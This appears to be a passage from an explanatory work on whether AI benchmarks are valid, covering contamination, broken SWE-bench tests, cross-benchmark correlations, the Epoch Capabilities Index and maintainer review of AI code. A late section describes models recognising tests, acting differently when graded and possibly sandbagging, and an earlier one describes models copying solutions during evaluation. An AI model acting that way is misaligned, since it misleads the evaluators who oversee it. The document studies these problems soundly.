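The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in a post on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

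The audit makes the 80.3% pass rate, about 587 of the 731 tasks, look suspicious. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, which raises that minimum to 105. The true numbers are higher if the model failed any sound tasks.

The model may have passed some broken tasks without having seen the answers, because a test that checks too little lets wrong answers pass. The pipeline put about 30 tasks in this low-coverage group, and the engineers put about 69 there. Even if the model passed all of them, that leaves at least 26 passes on other broken tasks by the pipeline's count and at least 36 by the engineers'. Some of these could be good guesses, since a model that has read a project's code may well choose the same function name as its programmers. The engineers also found more than one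 fault in some tasks, so a task listed under strict tests may have tests that are too weak in other respects.

Someone would have to read the repairs that passed to find out. If an incomplete repair passed, the test was probably weak. A repair that has two spaces where the instructions asked for one is much harder to explain unless the model had some knowledge of the answer.

The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's stored history. After the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Replacing one component was therefore enough to change the ranking, but the copying may explain only part of the change because the two benchmarks also contain different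 tasks.

### Contamination and how to detect it

Unlike copying from a project's history, which happens during the test, contamination happens earlier, when benchmark items or their answers get into a model's training data. Benchmarks made from public code are especially exposed to it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, argues that leading models were already trained on the bug reports, the discussions and often the exact fixes. Datacurve has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI found evidence of the same problem. Scale had tried to prevent contamination by choosing public projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. It hoped this would deter developers from training models on that code.

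The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a share c of the items is contaminated, and a model solves a share p of the clean items and a share q of the contaminated ones. Then

score = (1 − c)p + cq.

If a fifth of a benchmark's items are contaminated, a model that solves 50% of the clean items and 90% of the contaminated ones scores 58%, while an equally able model trained on none of the items scores 50%. A reader of the leaderboard would mistake the 8-point gap for a difference in ability.

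The most direct check is to ask a model for something it could know only from the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified items. GPT-5 knew the human-written fixes and could vary its approach over 15 turns, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not itself revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one item's bug report and fix, including the exact line numbers, from only the item's ID number. A chat version of GPT-5.2 recalled a fix to the web framework Django from the ID number and part of a sentence.

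OpenAI also counts an answer in which Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a few lines of code and the comment above them from memory, word for word. This evidence is weaker because the human repair deleted those lines. The model's training data may have included only an older version of the program, which the test provides anyway.

Items that a model should not be able to solve are better evidence of how much memory raised its score than items it can merely recall. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these items required a setting called edit_only that the bug report did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django might have added this setting around version 4.1, so it was apparently using what it remembered of the project's later history.

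Evaluators can also write new items of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new items. Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on new questions modelled on GSM8K, probably because of contamination. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, because harder questions would also lower scores. Designers can make later checks easier by keeping some items secret. They can also add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to remove the benchmark from their training data. A model that can complete the string was probably trained on the benchmark's files.

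No such check can prove that a model is free of contamination, since the model may retain the idea behind a repair without its wording. Developers can also inflate scores without any leak, an example of Goodhart's law, if they keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Audits look for faults inside a benchmark, but psychologists also validate a test by comparing it with other tests. If two tests measure the same construct, people who do well on one should do well on the other (*convergent validity*). Scores on either test should be less closely related to scores on tests of different constructs (*discriminant validity*). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies this reasoning to mathematics benchmarks. If scores on two of them are no more closely related to each other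 than to scores on a history quiz, there is little reason to think they measure mathematical ability in particular.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs with several methods and comparing every pair of results. The comparisons can show whether a test's format affects scores more than its content does. The invented correlations below illustrate both cases.

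| Pair of tests | If content matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Maths multiple-choice, maths written answers | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Maths multiple-choice, history multiple-choice | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maths multiple-choice, history written answers | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This method needs many test-takers and a set of tests that cover the same constructs in different ways, but like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, it doesn't require independent knowledge of the true value.

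### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted the method to 56 AI benchmarks. Of these, 17 concern capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The 53 models came from 31 families, and each answered at most 1,000 items per benchmark. They sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts themselves because designers describe their aims in so many ways. They kept 48 benchmarks, dropping four because the best model barely beat the median one and four others, including bAbI, because the rankings seemed to depend on whether models answered in the right format.

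In one study, the rank correlation between models' results on two benchmarks was on average 0.29 higher when both benchmarks were meant to measure the same capability than when both were meant to measure the same safety concept. Many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs of refusal benchmarks and many pairs of benchmarks for detecting unsafe text. A model that looks less biased than its rivals on one bias benchmark may therefore look more biased on another.

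Capability benchmarks agreed well with each other, even when they were meant to measure different capabilities. Excluding summarisation, which stood apart, the average correlation between two benchmarks was the same, to two decimal places, whether they were meant to measure the same capability or different ones. A reasoning benchmark therefore ranks models about as similarly to a knowledge benchmark as to another reasoning benchmark.

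Rankings ignore which items a model got right, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks where each answer is simply right or wrong. They used a model from educational testing in which each AI model m has an ability θ_m and each item i has a difficulty b_i:

P(m answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_i)).

An AI model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and about a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the study compared two versions of this statistical model, one in which an AI model has the same ability on both benchmarks and another in which it has a separate ability for each. It fitted both versions to four-fifths of the answers and checked how well each predicted the rest.

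They measured success by AUC, the chance that a version gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The table shows how much higher it was with separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Same capability | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
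| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming separate abilities helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks, so these answers are not evidence that reasoning and knowledge are distinct. Separate abilities were needed more often for the safety benchmarks, as the rankings had suggested. All the gains are small, though Desai and colleagues give narrow margins of error for them. They calculated those margins by resampling the items, so the margins do not show how much the results would change with a different set of AI models.

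Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests. Designers introduced benchmarks for it because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. The two kinds of benchmark clearly give different information, but they may both reflect a single trait, a general tendency to refuse, which raises refusal scores and lowers over-refusal scores. The large gain in the table doesn't show that there are two traits, because the version with one shared ability can't represent this opposite relationship unless one set of scores is reversed.

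The way a benchmark asks questions and scores answers also affected the rankings. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed much better than gender scores from different benchmarks did, by 0.72 on average. If the scores measured racial bias and gender bias, a gender score should agree best with gender scores from other benchmarks.

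Desai and colleagues also tried to predict how closely two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal would agree, based on whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, or free answers graded by a language model). Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified formats only by whether a language model graded the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

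The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects of format and concept are almost impossible to separate in these benchmarks. Language models graded the answers on every refusal benchmark except a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, and on none of the other benchmarks. The multiple-choice SG-Bench ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks, which is consistent with format mattering, but it is a single case. The comparison of race and gender scores is stronger evidence.

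BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark made up of questions about social situations. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype about men or because it misreads the text. Desai and colleagues found that the average absolute correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also note that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported for several commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

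Another bias benchmark, from a collection called DecodingTrust, asks models to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as race, gender and education, and checks whether the guesses differ between groups. Models' scores were more closely related to their knowledge than to their scores on other measures of bias, and the relationship with knowledge was negative. This may be because models that know more about existing inequality make guesses that differ more between groups. Whether such differences count as bias depends on how the benchmark's designers define it.

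The main results hold for newer models as well as older, weaker ones. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. The difference in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones. Changing the language model that graded some of the answers had little effect.

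Safety benchmarks can agree only weakly with each other without any of them being bad. Doctors rate newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. The signs need not be closely correlated, because the score is meant to combine different aspects of a baby's condition. "Bias" may similarly cover several separate problems. If so, one bias benchmark cannot show that a model is unbiased in general, just as a normal heart rate cannot show that a baby is healthy.

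### One general ability, or several that rise together?

The correlations between capability benchmarks don't necessarily make the benchmarks invalid. Reasoning and knowledge tests may rank models alike because models have a real general ability that helps with both. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and this doesn't make a vocabulary test a bad test of vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such a general ability, but there is some evidence that one exists. In a study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns summarises, a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results among 591 models.

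Distinct abilities can also produce this pattern if they grow together. Among children aged six to sixteen, reading and arithmetic scores are closely related because older children are better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the relationship is weaker, and the two skills are easier to tell apart. Model size could have the same effect in AI as age does here, if larger models are better at both of two distinct abilities.

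Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

The thesis then looks for the abilities behind the scores with a factor model,

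x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, L shows how strongly each ability affects each task, and e is the error specific to each task. With five abilities, one dominated, accounting for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then made two changes. The abilities could now depend on a model's size, and they affected scores along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a test. The largest ability now accounted for 41%, and two others for 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant ability was only a stand-in for size.

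The thesis's other results do not support this conclusion well. A version with the curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone was enough to remove the dominant ability. Size had also explained less than half of the variation in that ability. The number of abilities researchers find seems to depend partly on how they convert percentages into amounts of ability, the same difficulty that makers of thermometers had with degrees. Kearns's model predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis somewhat better than an older method did, but chance could easily have produced the difference.

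More correlations between existing models are unlikely to show whether abilities are separate or general, because developers usually improve size, data and training methods together. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they take several copies of one model, give some of them extra training in mathematics, and test all of them on mathematics and legal reasoning. If only the mathematics scores rose, the two abilities would be separable, even if they are closely correlated across existing models. If both rose, a general ability would become more plausible, provided that the extra training had not simply taught the models to handle the test format. Researchers could check for this by putting the same questions in several formats, and could use new questions to rule out contamination.

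Finding a general ability would help justify the capability benchmarks, but it would make the accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, harder to interpret. If the score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer could report progress on bias without changing how the model treats people when the text is ambiguous enough to allow a stereotyped answer.

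## Predictive validity: whether better scores go with better performance elsewhere

A company that only wants to choose a good model can use a "reasoning" benchmark without settling what reasoning is, as long as the scores have predictive validity. Researchers can check this by measuring the same models on both the benchmark and a criterion.

### How to test a prediction

Ideally the criterion is an outcome someone cares about, such as the share of repairs that engineers keep. Researchers often use a second test instead because it is much cheaper. They run a set of models on the benchmark and the second test, then calculate how closely the results agree, usually with a rank correlation. Each model counts as one data point however many items it answers, so a study of 20 models is small even if the benchmark has 10,000 items.

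A high correlation may only reflect the fact that large models tend to do better than small ones at almost everything. To find out, researchers can calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part that a third variable explains. If x is the benchmark score, y the criterion and z the model's size, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose scores correlate with the criterion at 0.72 and with model size at 0.9, and the criterion correlates with size at 0.8. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8, which is zero. The benchmark still predicts the criterion, but someone who already knew the models' sizes would learn nothing more about it from the scores. Researchers can control for general capability in the same way, using scores on unrelated tests in place of size.

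A stricter check is to predict results for models that played no part in working out the relationship. It isn't enough to leave out one model at a time, because developers release models in families that share training data and methods, and a formula could do well on one model by learning from its siblings. Researchers therefore leave out a whole family, fit the formula to the others, and repeat this for each family. They can summarise the result as

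R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the predicted result for a model and ȳ is the average result. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

### A perfect ranking can hide two problems

The invented figures below show the benchmark scores of six models and the share of bugs that each one fixes at two companies.

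| Model | Benchmark | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 31% |
| D | 76% | 38% | 40% |
| E | 78% | 39% | 37% |
| F | 80% | 40% | 40% |

At the first company, the models rank in the same order as on the benchmark, so the rank correlation is 1. But each model fixes only half as many bugs as expected from its score, so a manager who expected model F to fix 80% would see it fix 40%. Halving every result leaves any correlation unchanged, so the shortfall can't be detected from correlations.

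The second company's results are similar, except that each model's success rate differs from half its score by up to two points. The rank correlation is still 0.90, and the ordinary correlation, which uses the percentages, is 0.99. But among the top three models, both correlations are exactly zero. Model D has the lowest score of the three and ties for the best result.

Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. The six models differ by up to 60 points on the benchmark, so errors of two points hardly affect the overall pattern. The top three differ by only four points, and the same errors hide any relationship. If the success rate is half the score plus a random error, the expected correlation is roughly

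r = 0.5s / √(0.25s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and e that of the errors. With e at 2 points, r is 0.98 when s is 20 points and 0.45 when s is 2 points.

Most buyers are choosing among the best few models, whose scores fall in a narrow range. A correlation from a study that included much weaker models can give these buyers too much confidence. Trying the top models on more bugs helps if the errors come from chance, but not if model E is worse suited to this company's code than its score suggests.

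### The ImageNet replication

The best early evidence for ranking claims comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on which researchers had been trying to improve scores for almost a decade. In ImageNet, a model has to name what a photograph shows. CIFAR-10 is the same task with tiny pictures and only ten categories.

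They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and paid workers on the same online platform to check them using the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students did the job of the original student labellers. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

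Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would be expected to score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%. Scores on the old test therefore overstate performance on the new one, but the ranking of the models holds. Gains also carry over at nearly the same size, since a gain of 10 points on the old test went with a gain of about 11 on the new one.

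Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the fall. Chance could account for only about one point on a test of 10,000 pictures. Tuning to the particular pictures in the old test fits the results poorly, because later models, which had benefited from more years of tuning, lost less accuracy than earlier ones. The third explanation is that the new pictures may have been slightly harder. When the team used only the easiest pictures it had collected, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Small decisions about which pictures to keep had changed accuracy by as much as five years of progress had.

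The ranking was less stable at the top. The model PNASNet came first on the old test, with 82.9%, and third on the new one. NASNet rose from fourth, with 82.5%, to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test, with a margin of error of almost a point, so their order there isn't meaningful. Much further down, AlexNet was 64th on both tests.

The new test was as similar to the old one as its makers could manage. The result therefore supports a claim about how models rank on new pictures from the same source, which is much easier to establish than a claim about how models tested on Flickr photographs would rank on hospital scans. It also shows that heavy use of a benchmark doesn't always make its rankings unreliable. However, these models were not trained on text from across the internet, as language models are, and that text may include a benchmark's answers.

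### Do commonsense benchmarks predict anything else?

This test is harder for language models when the second task differs from the first. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined four popular benchmarks for common sense, the background knowledge about people and objects that speakers rarely state. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can tell how an everyday scene would plausibly continue. Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers how objects behave.

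All four benchmarks already had repaired versions. GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQA drop problematic items, while Physical IQA-RUP and WinoWhat, which Gevers and Daelemans had created with two colleagues, reword the original items. Gevers and Daelemans wanted to know whether the repairs made the benchmarks better at predicting results elsewhere.

The researchers ran 23 models from six families on the originals, the repaired versions and eight other tasks that also require unstated knowledge. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Three control benchmarks covered grammar (BLiMP), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), and mathematics and logic (part of MMLU-Redux). The researchers calculated which of the listed options each model assigned the highest probability, so the wording of a model's answer did not affect the results.

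The table shows how well commonsense scores helped predict each task for a family left out of the analysis. Gevers and Daelemans measured success by accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare and common answer categories equal weight.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Useful prediction for new families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | Work out what a mistaken person believes | 192 | Yes, on both measures |
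| TRIP | Track physical changes through a story | about 100 | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | Find what a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | Weakly, on both measures |
| Implicature | Find what a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 | On macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Recognise a request that isn't phrased as one | 64 | On macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | Fill in a missing time in a conversation | 60 | On accuracy, the only measure used |
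| CEI | Identify what a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | Classify sarcastic remarks | about 100 | No |

The improvement was large for the first two tasks. For accuracy on False Beliefs, a formula using only model size and the control benchmarks had an R² of about −0.28, and adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks resemble the benchmarks most closely, since both ask a model to choose the option that fits a described situation.

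Benchmark scores can predict performance on a task even when higher-scoring models do worse on it, because a formula can use a negative correlation as easily as a positive one. Several commonsense benchmarks correlated negatively with macro-F1 on Implicature, so a buyer who picked the model with the highest score on one of them would tend to get a model that did worse on Implicature.

The rankings would not have helped buyers much on the other tasks either. A model's accuracy rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by an average of 5.7 to 6.3 places, depending on the benchmark. With random rankings of the 23 models, the average difference would be about 7.7 places. Gevers and Daelemans also compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each task. They divided the number of models on both lists by the number on either, so one shared model gives 0.2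 and two give 0.5. The average never exceeded 0.25, so the lists typically had about one model in common.

It is unclear whether common sense explains even the successful predictions. After Gevers and Daelemans accounted for model size, model family and scores on the control benchmarks, they found no statistically significant correlation between any commonsense benchmark and any further task. With only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real relationship. The predictions for new families are better evidence that the scores add information, but they are based on only six families, and Gevers and Daelemans treat them as descriptive.

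Overall, the common-sense benchmarks predicted tasks of their own kind slightly less well than tasks of other kinds. If they measured separate kinds of common sense, Social IQA should have predicted the social tasks best, and Physical IQA the physical ones. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern among capability benchmarks, where two tests of different abilities ranked models about as similarly as two tests of the same ability.

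### Why the repairs did not help

Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals. A rank correlation depends only on order, so a repair that keeps the order can't improve the correlation. Ambiguous items and items with wrong answers may well have lowered every model's score, but if they lowered all the scores by similar amounts, removing those items would make the scores more accurate without changing the ranking.

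WinoWhat, which rewords WinoGrande's sentences, produced a different ranking of models and was a worse predictor of their False Beliefs scores. The rank correlation with False Beliefs fell from 0.88 for the original WinoGrande to 0.35 for WinoWhat. Rewording the sentences may have removed clues that models were exploiting, or it may have changed what the items test. The correlations alone aren't enough to tell which.

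Repairing benchmarks is still useful. A score is easier to interpret when fewer items are faulty, and the SWE-bench audits found faults large enough to limit how high scores could go. But the claim that a repaired benchmark also better predicts performance on other tasks needs separate evidence.

The eight further tasks have problems of their own, because they are tests too. CEI has only 31 items, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 points. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation. In the standard formula,

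observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y),

so a perfect benchmark can't correlate at more than about 0.71 with a task whose reliability is 0.5. This might explain the failure on CEI. It is a poor explanation for Implicature, where some correlations were significantly negative.

Gevers and Daelemans tested models released between 2022 and 2024, including some that were very weak by the standards of 2026. A wide range of ability should make prediction easier, so the failures are more striking, and the successes should reassure us less when we compare the best current models. None of the tasks measured whether a model's answers helped somebody do a job.

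### A proposal to rank agents by how well their ranks hold up

Designers could build predictive validity into a leaderboard instead of testing it after the benchmark has become popular. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. Its main example is AssetOpsBench, in which agents handle maintenance problems with industrial equipment.

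They describe three tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest ranks agents on a random part of the benchmark and checks whether the ranking holds on the rest. A harder one leaves out a whole type of equipment, to see whether agents that do best on chillers also do best on hydraulic pumps. In the third, evaluators change details that should make no difference, for example by rewording a request, renaming "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06" or adding irrelevant information. This last test applies Regnault's method to agents, since it checks whether results that should agree actually do.

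Patel and colleagues would then combine the results into a score for each agent,

PV = α × (average score) − β × (spread of its rank across the tests) − γ × (spread of its scores across tasks),

but they have not yet chosen the weights. The formula has an obvious weakness, which is that an agent loses as much for rising from tenth place to second under new conditions as for falling from second to tenth.

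Their case that current rankings are unstable relies partly on a contest with 149 teams. Entrants could see their rank on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then tested agents on a hidden set. For planning, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among 20 teams, although scores on the hidden tasks were 11.3 points lower on average. For carrying out tasks, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the 95% range ran from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning result is stronger evidence, and in that case the rankings carried over fairly well. The planning correlation might have been higher if the public scores had been finer, because the 20 teams had only eight different scores between them and many were tied.

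Recht and colleagues found that a modest change lowered accuracy but left the rankings mostly intact. However, the proposal also cites their work as a case where the rankings did not hold.

Patel and colleagues ran no new experiments, but they name results that would count against their position. For example, they would give it up if rankings on the original and new tasks correlated at 0.85 or more on most of the tests. Another of their conditions, that the top ten under the new method overlap with the old top ten by less than 0.85, is easier to meet than it looks. Replacing a single agent is enough, because the two lists then share nine of their eleven distinct agents, an overlap of 0.82.

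### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't separate models that all score near 0% or near 100%. Models from different years are also hard to compare, because developers stop reporting benchmarks that have become too easy. Epoch AI addresses both problems by putting many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method.

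Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and the expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

This is the curve that Desai and colleagues fitted to single items, applied here to whole benchmarks. If the slope is 0.2, a model whose capability is ten points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and one ten points below should score 12%. A program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

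Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that weren't tested on the same ones. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. OTIS Mock AIME must therefore be much harder. GPT-5 scored 87% on it, so the program can place GPT-5 far above GPT-4 even without a GSM8K score for GPT-5.

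The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the fit to the data. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

### What the index predicts

Ho and colleagues tested whether models' capability scores predict their *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers fitted a line using about 60% of the models for which METR had results and checked it on the rest. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62, and SWE-bench Verified's predictions were worse than guessing the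 average for every model.

An average over many benchmarks should be a better guide than any single benchmark, since their individual quirks partly cancel out. But this test was fairly easy, because the random split could put models from the same family on both sides and both measures rise with a model's release date. METR's tasks are also tests themselves, mostly of software skills.

The index also matches the benchmarks that go into it. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its capability estimates explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. The estimates were calculated partly from those same scores, so this shows that one number summarises the data well, but it is weaker evidence about tests that were not used to calculate it. Epoch AI makes the same point about the index's median rank correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, which have an average correlation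 of 0.73 with each other.

Even so, two models with the same index value can get very different scores on a benchmark. Versions of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an index value of 138.6, but one scored 40% on OTIS Mock AIME and the other 73%. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Anthropic's models have done better on programming benchmarks than expected from their general index values, and worse in mathematics, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A company choosing a model for programming would do better to use Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering.

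Restriction of range is a problem here too. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.7 (90% range 140.9 to 143.7) and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a value of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These ranges overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain. The difference of more than 20 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is not in doubt.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their index doesn't account for a model's speed or price. They also acknowledge that its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work. The scaffolds and budgets used in testing often differ from those in real products. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without any change in the models.

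Developers can also raise a model's score on the index by training it to do well on the benchmarks included. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more than others, so the index may overstate how close these models are to the leading ones. Epoch AI has also graded models by hand on tasks from its own work, a criterion closer to what a buyer cares about.

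### Models that can tell a test from real use

All of these predictions assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. But a language model often has enough information to guess that it is being tested. The test may contain an oddly neat problem, for example, or a request that no real user would make.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests of AI systems from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read each record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the system. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

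The 12 models distinguished tests from real use with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Some of this success may come from superficial clues. Three-quarters of the test records were chats, compared with just over half of the real ones, so the format alone gave some information. All the judging models also tended to see work by one version of Claude as more like real use than work by other systems. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 37 open-weight models, found that several apparent detectors of tests were mostly detecting the tests' format. But it also found that some models became more or less willing to fulfil harmful requests depending on whether the prompt described the situation as real, hypothetical or graded.

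Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures show what the models can recognise, and not whether they would think about it unprompted or act differently as a result. Recognition distorts a score only if behaviour also changes. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it takes them for a test and 80% when it doesn't. It recognises 70% of test items and mistakes 10% of real requests for tests. Its refusal rates will be

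in the test: 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%,

in use: 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 80% = 81.5%.

The test overstates the model's safety by 9 points. If the model refused 80% of harmful requests whether or not it recognized a test, its ability to spot tests would not distort the result.

The error can also be in the opposite direction, because a model might hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. Rankings are reliable only if the error is about the same for every model. That is unlikely when some models recognise tests much better than others, and the model that recognises them best could end up at the top of a safety leaderboard. Checking the result against a second benchmark may not expose the problem, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the other. Evaluators would need to compare the scores with what the models do for real users.

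## Benchmark scores and useful work in software and offices

The tests in SWE-bench Verified do not check whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Researchers can find out by asking the maintainers, who may reject a fix that works.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reported a study of how maintainers judged such repairs. It recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes, which five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

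Maintainers differ in taste, so they send back some good code whoever wrote it. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accept its work half as often as human work. The benchmark scores need no such adjustment, because every human repair passes the tests.

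Benchmark scores were on average 24.2 points higher than acceptance rates after the adjustment (standard error 2.7), and 34.9 points higher without it. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the items, while maintainers accepted its repair on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a small check on 27 items, it found only one where a valid repair had failed the tests.

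The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The figure's 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%. The gap would still be about 16 points at 55% and would be about 30 points at 81%.

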